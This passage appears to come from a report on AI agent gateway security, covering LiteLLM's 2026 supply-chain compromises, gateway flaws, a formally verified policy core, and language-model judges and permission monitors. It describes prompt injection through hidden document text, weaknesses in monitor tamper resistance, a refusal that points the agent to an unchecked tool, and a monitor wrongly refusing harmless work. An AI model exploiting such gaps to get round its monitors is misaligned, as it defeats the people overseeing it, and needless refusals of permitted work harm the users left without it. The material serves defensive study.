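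The adapters change often. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* lists 242 new models, though many of them probably needed little new code. In July, an adapter began moving some instructions to a different place in requests from Claude Code to Amazon's Bedrock. The answers were still correct, but the provider could reuse much less of its earlier work, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. There were no other symptoms, and an adapter error that weakened a security check might have had none.

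Protective code can cause failures too. In September, a function that masks credentials contributed to runaway memory use at one customer, whose gateway went down and returned thousands of errors. The function had worked correctly on the data it was written for, but a one-line change applied it to data with a different structure.

Until July, LiteLLM's tool gateway also had no single component that determined which credential a call should use. LiteLLM fixed this in a two-week period when it shipped 134 bug fixes. That pace is good for customers but makes inspection difficult, because a line-by-line review finished in June would have been out of date in July.

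Dependencies multiply the risk. If a gateway relies on *n* packages, and each has an independent probability *q* of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the gateway depends on 50 packages and each has an independent 1% chance of publishing a malicious release (an invented rate), the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Not every malicious release would reach the gateway, since the operator may not install it before it is taken down.

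### The compromised package of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. Their code was designed to collect cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines and any secrets in environment variables, and send them to an outside server. The same day, Coopersmith (2026) warned in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that version 1.82.8 could take secrets from a machine even if no program on it used LiteLLM.

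The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a scanner for known security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. The attackers reportedly used stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM's publishing account, then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. The maintainers found no malicious code in LiteLLM's own source, so even a perfect review of that source would have missed the problem. Economy of mechanism therefore has to cover the systems that build and publish a checker as well as the checker itself. The incident also suggests a failure of least privilege, because a scanner has to read code but doesn't need access to the credentials used to publish it.

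The compromise spared several kinds of deployment:

- LiteLLM's official container image, which specifies the exact version of each dependency
- LiteLLM's own cloud service
- copies that people had installed from the source code on GitHub
- installations that stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

Most of the people at risk had asked for the latest version, or used other software that did so for them. Asking for the latest version means accepting in advance whatever the publisher releases next, but if the request names an exact version, someone has to decide to accept a new one.

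LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the maintainers' credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It also compared published versions 1.78.0 through 1.82.6 with their source code and found them clean. On 30 March, it released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that scans and tests now run in isolated environments, validation and release use separate repositories, and publishing to PyPI no longer relies on a long-lived credential. LiteLLM also began signing its container images so that operators could verify where they came from.

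### Where the figure of 2,500 organisations comes from

In August, news reports said that the LiteLLM attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations. The figure comes from the security company CloudSEK, which cautions that its numbers are a reconstruction and need independent verification (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) describes these organisations as "potentially exposed".

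Such estimates are based on stolen files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another company, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 files. About 119,000 of them were data dumps from build machines, which Hudson Rock tied to 2,488 business domains. The figure of 434,000 affected build pipelines in news reports appears to be a count of files. A third company, StepSecurity, counted 2,186 organisations for 19 to 24 March, according to Corgea (2026).

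SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. Their secrets must have leaked earlier in the campaign, which began with Trivy. The remaining 5%, about 125 organisations, isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims either, because some of the earlier organisations may also have installed the packages, and some of the later ones may have lost data only through Trivy. So 2,500 is a plausible estimate for the whole campaign but a poor one for LiteLLM alone.

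### A second compromise through the new pipeline

The new release process did not prevent another compromise. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, and this time the container images were affected too. A valid signature proves that a file came from the holder of the signing key, so signing gave no protection once an attacker could direct the pipeline that used the key.

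*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to an experimental platform on which the company ran its own coding agents. In May, a file in a public repository exposed the platform's master key. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. The platform also held a token with full owner access to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although its agents only needed to propose code changes. An intruder who used the key in October therefore gained control of all the company's repositories.

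LiteLLM had a safeguard based on separation of privilege. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder had stolen two engineers' credentials. But Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the restriction anyway, so the safeguard had never been independent of that token.

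The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, and the container images stayed up for almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

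The company set out to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, and it replaced its signing key. In November, it switched to a signing method that needs no stored key. The new method leaves one fewer secret to steal, but on its own it wouldn't stop someone who controls the pipeline from signing a malicious release.

### Gateways as targets

The provider keys that a gateway stores are valuable to attackers. In October, the intruder searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for such keys, according to Jensen and Wang.

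Attackers have also exploited flaws in the gateway software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA added a database injection flaw in LiteLLM in May 2026, and that attackers had exploited it within days of the flaw's publication. A command injection flaw followed in June. *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that LiteLLM appeared again in September, alongside Artifactory, the product behind OpenAI's package service.

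LiteLLM's own advisories include two authentication bypasses, each limited to certain configurations. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes one that affects only an optional login method, which is off by default. LiteLLM fixed the other in version 1.84.0. An authentication bypass is especially serious in a gateway because the gateway must know who is calling to enforce rules about who may do what. In December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) listed a critical flaw of another type that lets someone read files without logging in.

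A fix protects only the operators who install it. In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported a warning about two flaws, one of which LiteLLM had fixed in the spring in version 1.83.0. Operators also make mistakes that no fix can correct. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Wiz found 294 of 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet accepted an example administrator key. The share among all gateways may be lower, because careful operators are less likely to expose one to the internet.

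Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can use AI agents to work out the flaw from the change. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) therefore describes a plan to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before making them public. Organisations with access get time to upgrade, but everyone else keeps running the flawed version without knowing about the flaw.

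This long record doesn't show that LiteLLM is less secure than its competitors. The project is open source, pays people who report serious flaws, commissioned an outside audit and publishes detailed incident reports. A closed gateway might have just as many flaws that nobody outside the company has found.

### A small core that makes the decisions

An alternative is to put the decision in a small core, separate from everything else. The adapters and dashboards can then be large, provided they can't run a tool without the core's verdict. Agenra, the policy language mentioned earlier, has a core written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The proofs cover the same functions that run, so nobody has to trust that a separate mathematical model matches the code.

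In the main example that Shivakumar and colleagues use, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. The core handles the proposed email as follows:

1. It looks for a matching permission in two lists, the user's and the application's, and provisionally reserves one use from each. The recipient has to match the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
2. It checks the rules on where data may go. A call that no rule allows fails, and a rule that forbids the call overrides one that allows it.
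3. It checks that the text came from the step that selects the report's public fields. Identical text from another step doesn't qualify.
4. If every check passes, it deducts the reserved uses before the email tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, so the agent can't retry its way to a second email.

Each label in Agenra has three parts: a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* and a mark *t* for whether the source is trusted. When a call combines two inputs, the core computes

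(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, belongs to all the categories of both, and counts as trusted only if both inputs do. Suppose outgoing email must be labelled Public. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permitted email can then contain anything derived from a confidential source, unless the data passed through a step that the application trusts to release it. The running system satisfies a restricted form of this theorem. Within its assumptions, the proof covers every possible text and sequence of calls, which testing couldn't do.

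Those assumptions are substantial. The application must label its sources correctly and track every input. The tools must do only what their declarations state, and a release step must remove the secrets from the text, not just change its label. The proofs also assume that the core handles one call at a time. The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core must still be trusted, as must Lean's compiler and runtime. An error in the Python code could make the core approve a description of a call that doesn't match the call itself.

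The core also enforces whatever policy it receives, including a bad one. The policy in the main evaluation checked which step had produced the outgoing text but not what that step had worked on. Shivakumar and colleagues point out this gap and give an additional rule that closes it. A company with hundreds of rules should expect more such gaps, since specialists left one in a policy for a single email.

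Changes to a policy can also have surprising effects. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the permission for B comes first in the list. An administrator then widens that first permission to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened permission and leaves none for B. Widening the permission has therefore blocked a legitimate task. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

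Agenra can check whether a change preserves existing workflows. The researchers wrote 51 changes to test it, and it certified all 21 that preserved workflows and none of the other 30. Because they chose these cases themselves, the result is weak evidence of how often the check would succeed on real changes, although Agenra also certified one from an open-source application. A change that preserves workflows can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two breaks nothing but allows a second copy of the report to go out.

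If a gateway's verified core had run in the same process as the malicious LiteLLM packages, it would not have protected the gateway, because the packages could have called the tools without going through the core. To prevent this, a company would need to run the core separately, with few dependencies, and give the tool credentials only to that separate part.

### One gateway or several checks

A central gateway gives a company one policy to review, one log to search and one place to tighten a rule during an incident. It also keeps provider keys out of dozens of applications. But if it goes down, every agent that depends on it may stop, and an intruder who controls it may be able to bypass all its rules.

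A second check helps only to the extent that it fails independently. Suppose two checks miss fractions *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful calls, and a shared fault disables both for a fraction *c* of the time. If they otherwise fail independently, the fraction that gets past both is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful calls. If they fail independently, 0.25% of harmful calls get past both. If a shared fault also disables both checks 2% of the time, about 2.2% get through, nearly all because of that fault. A third check with the same weakness would barely help. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether a single credential, supplier or administrator could disable two checks at once, as the owner's token could in LiteLLM's release process.

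Additional checks also have drawbacks that add up. If two checks each wrongly refuse a different 1% of harmless calls, together they refuse 2%. Each check needs updates, and its rules may become inconsistent with the others. If every check stores the provider keys, a thief has more places to steal them from. A small second check that holds no keys is therefore better than another full gateway.

For the finance agent, the company could keep its detailed rules in the central gateway and add to its mail server a rule that blocks all email from the agent to outside addresses until the earnings release. The mail server shares no code or credentials with the gateway, so the rule would still hold if someone took over the gateway. However, the agent couldn't send even harmless outside email before the release. Someone would also have to update the release date in two places, but if the company postponed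 the release and updated only one, the check with the new date would still block the results.

The gateway also needs limits, because it runs other people's code and holds valuable keys. It only needs to reach the model providers, tools and supporting services the company has approved, so its network can block every other destination. The March packages sent stolen secrets to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM, and such a rule would probably have blocked the transfer from a gateway machine. It would not have protected developers who installed the same packages on laptops with unrestricted internet access.

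## Can a language model be the checker?

A mail server can block the finance agent's outside email by checking only the addresses. The company's actual policy is harder to enforce because it covers unreleased quarterly results, and the address doesn't show whether a message contains them. A sentence such as "the autumn went far better than we told the market" could disclose the results without giving a figure. A colleague in finance would recognise the disclosure, and designers want a language model as the checker because it might too.

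### Rules about meaning

People state policies in terms of meaning, such as "do not share sensitive results", while a gateway receives commands, addresses and strings of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this semantic gap. Agents widen it by using many kinds of tools. An agent could disclose results through an email tool, a shell command or a click on a web page, and a fixed rule would have to recognise the disclosure in each form.

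Many rules don't need a model, however. In Google Cloud's example of a judge model, the judge rejects an $89 refund because a rule forbids automated refunds of more than $75. Ordinary code can compare two numbers, and it gives the same answer every time. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes another Google design, in which a gateway uses fixed checks to enforce transaction limits and find card numbers. If someone asks the agent to ignore its safety instructions and refund $10,000, the gateway can block the request before any money moves. Google recommends automated tests to confirm that such checks still work after the prompt or model changes. A judge model is most useful for rules that code can't express, like the one about quarterly results.

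### How Google's judge reaches a verdict

Google's semantic governance policies use a language model as the checker. The model receives the proposed call, the conversation, the company's rules, the user's current request and a list of the available tools.

The judge tests for a match with the request and for compliance with the rules. The table applies both tests to the three cases that Google published for the finance agent, as Pogorelec reports them.

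| Proposed call | Matches the request? | Complies with the policy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Yes | No, the recipients are outside the company | Deny |
| Delete drafts, as hidden text in a document instructs | No | The policy doesn't mention deletions | Deny |

Each test catches a case that the other would miss. An administrator can turn off the comparison with the user's request, so that verdicts depend only on the rules. The deletion would then probably go ahead, since the company's one rule is about recipients. A rule can also be limited to a single tool. If the company attached its policy only to the email tool and later gave the agent a chat tool, the judge would not apply the policy to chat messages.

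The judge's reason in a denial message may reveal confidential information. Google Cloud therefore lets administrators write a fixed message for users to see instead. The engine logs each verdict with its reason.

Google's example policy applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority" (NDAs are non-disclosure agreements). Arguments in a conversation can influence a language model, so whoever writes the rule has to anticipate them. Code that compares addresses would not need this wording, because no argument can change its result.

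Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. The Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes recommends reviewing verdicts in a non-blocking mode before enforcing them, and using the policies alongside other controls and legal reviews.

This variation also means that a judge needs more testing. A single test shows how a fixed rule treats a particular email, because the rule will treat that email the same way every time. To be similarly confident about how a judge treats that one email, a tester would need about 300 error-free trials, the number given earlier for checking a whole formal policy. Those trials still wouldn't show how the judge treats the same message in different words.

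### The judge as a reference monitor

Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A gateway can invoke a judge model as reliably as any other checker, because ordinary code decides when to call it. Gaps, such as streamed replies that go unscreened, come from the software around the judge.

Tamper resistance is harder. An agent can't change the software of a judge that runs on separate infrastructure, but the judge bases its verdict on text that the agent and outsiders wrote. Li and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind as outside the agent but not outside the data. In the deletion case, the conversation probably includes the planning document with its hidden instruction.

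Operating systems reduced a similar problem by using hardware support to mark each area of memory as writable or executable, but not both. This makes it harder for an attacker to pass off incoming data as instructions. A language model has no equivalent. Google supplies the user's request as a separate input, which should help, but a model still processes all its inputs together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently got past attempts to separate instructions from data with markers in the text.

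A judge model falls furthest short on verifiability. Reviewers can read the company's policy, but they can't inspect a neural network and determine its verdict in every case. Li and colleagues graded existing defences against Anderson's three requirements and gave only partial credit for verifiability to monitors whose correctness depends on a model. Formal policy engines outside the model met all three requirements, while rules in the agent's own prompt met none.

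### An experiment with two permission monitors

The same study tested two model-based monitors in coding agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether certain actions may run, and Codex CLI has a similar reviewer. A script proposed the actions in place of the agent, and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol was the monitor in both products.

To test what happens when a monitor breaks down, the researchers replaced its answer with five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. All ten combinations of product and failure ended in a block after one to three minutes of retries, so both products failed closed in these tests. Google Cloud's sample configuration for its own engine is also set to fail closed.

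The researchers then measured false alarms by running six harmless actions five times each. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Only 15 actions reached Claude Code's monitor, which approved 14. It refused the other as "irreversible local destruction", although the action affected only a harmless test file. The refusal message also included a note that the agent could try another tool, which may not have the same check.

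These samples are small. For 14 approvals out of 15, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of wrong refusals is about 1.2% to 30%. Even at the lower bound, a task with 50 reviewed actions would have at least one wrong refusal about 45% of the time, if the errors were independent. Codex CLI's 30 approvals came from only six different actions, so they are weaker evidence than approvals of 30 different actions would be. Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's own models, so its customers may get different results.

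Reviewing actions this way also takes much more computing than a rule that compares addresses, which uses no tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each reviewed action used about 6,000 input tokens in Codex CLI and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code. Google's judge may need fewer, since a sample log entry from Google Cloud shows 1,859 tokens for one refund.

Both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent controls. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. This supports the concern about tamper resistance, but it doesn't show that anyone can mislead these monitors in practice. To limit the risk of misuse, Li and colleagues chose not to try to make a monitor approve a harmful action.

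The experiment therefore measured false alarms but not missed attacks. OpenAI tested auto-review after the Hugging Face incident and reported how it handled dangerous actions, but not how often it raised false alarms. A company choosing a judge needs to know both its false-alarm rate and its missed-attack rate.

### Would a robust enough model be sufficient?

Many researchers prefer to make the models themselves resistant to attack, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as the dominant approach in the field. Such defences reduce successful attacks, and models can interpret requests that no fixed rule covers. If models keep improving, a model used as a judge should also make fewer mistakes without anyone rewriting the policy.

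The experiments on coding agents offer some support, because the model often avoided errors that the software would have allowed. But this protection was uneven. When Li and colleagues put a false date in a note, the agents checked the system clock and ignored the note in all 30 runs. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies mainly that a probabilistic judge offers no precise contract. No specification defines which actions the judge will allow after a given sequence of events, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy consistently.

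The objection to a judge model is that nobody has put a limit on an attacker's chance of fooling it. Cryptography also leaves an attacker some chance of success, but cryptographers can put a limit on that chance if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe. Making the judge deterministic wouldn't provide such a limit, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same text may still give a different answer when an attacker changes the text.

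A second model may help less than expected. The paper cites research in which attacks got past both a model and its guard. If a company uses the same model as agent and judge, both may also make the same mistake, which would remove most of the benefit of a second check.

But a formal policy's precise contract may be the wrong one. For instance, the rule about example.com addresses lets the results through to the mailing list that includes the outside consultant, while a judge that has the list of members might refuse. Companies often have to choose between code that reliably enforces an approximation of their policy and a model that applies the actual policy less reliably. A judge's lack of a contract is a strong reason not to make it the only barrier against serious harm, but it can still be useful alongside other barriers.

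### Letting a model interpret and code enforce

Hybrid designs try to get the benefits of both models and code. In CaMeL, a model writes a plan, and an interpreter made of ordinary code runs it and enforces the policy. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent combine a model's reasoning with checks that run as code. Claude Code combines its monitor with permission rules and an optional sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that these approaches offer different guarantees.

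It also matters how a hybrid combines the two verdicts. A cautious design runs a call only if both the fixed rules and the judge allow it:

allowed = rules allow AND judge allows

A mistaken judge can then block useful work, but it can't permit anything that the rules forbid. Google's engine fits this pattern because, according to Google Cloud, it complements ordinary access controls and does not override them. A judge that answers approval requests in place of a person is riskier, because its mistakes can let through actions that a person would otherwise have reviewed.

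For the finance agent, code could limit outside email to approved contacts, such as the company's auditors, and the judge could check those messages for unreleased results. If the judge missed a disclosure, only approved contacts would receive the results.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose a hybrid that accounts for the model's uncertainty. A classifier estimates the probability that a file or message is sensitive. Fixed rules, written in the logic language Datalog, then carry these probabilities through the agent's actions, and the monitor blocks a call if the overall risk is too high.

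One of their examples shows how a monitor can miss a combined risk if it turns each estimate into a yes or no. An agent wants to send an outside service a request based on two messages. The classifier gives a 45% chance that one message refers to confidential business and a 25% chance that the other does. If the monitor applies a 50% threshold to each message separately, it treats both as harmless and allows the request. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not, so a 50% threshold on the combined risk would block the request.

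Errors that occur together cause another problem. Suppose an agent removes sensitive details from one file, merges it with a second file and sends the result to an outside vendor. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive and the second a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

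But the tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that the first file contains. In the worst case, the redacted file is still sensitive 10% of the time, and never at the same time as the second file. The risk is then

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it will stop this transfer only if it uses the worst-case calculation. The difference can be much larger. Running the same redaction tool twice appears to cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, but if the tool misses the same detail both times, the rate stays at 10%.

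Calculating the exact worst case is impractical during a long run, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added fact. The monitor instead calculates an upper bound on the worst case, which takes less time. This may block some harmless calls, but it doesn't underestimate the risk if the input probabilities are right. On standard benchmarks for agents that use terminals and tools, Solko-Breslin and colleagues found that their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

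The method brings a model's judgement closer to having a guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that attackers can't change the classifier's failure rate, which engineers estimate by testing it on examples with known answers. This assumption is reasonable if the classifier reads only text from sources the company trusts, or if its developers have made it robust to the changes an attacker could make. It is much less reasonable for an email or web page whose author may want to mislead the classifier. The company could rely on the estimated failure rate while the finance agent works only with internal documents, then switch to fixed limits on recipients once the agent has read anything from outside.
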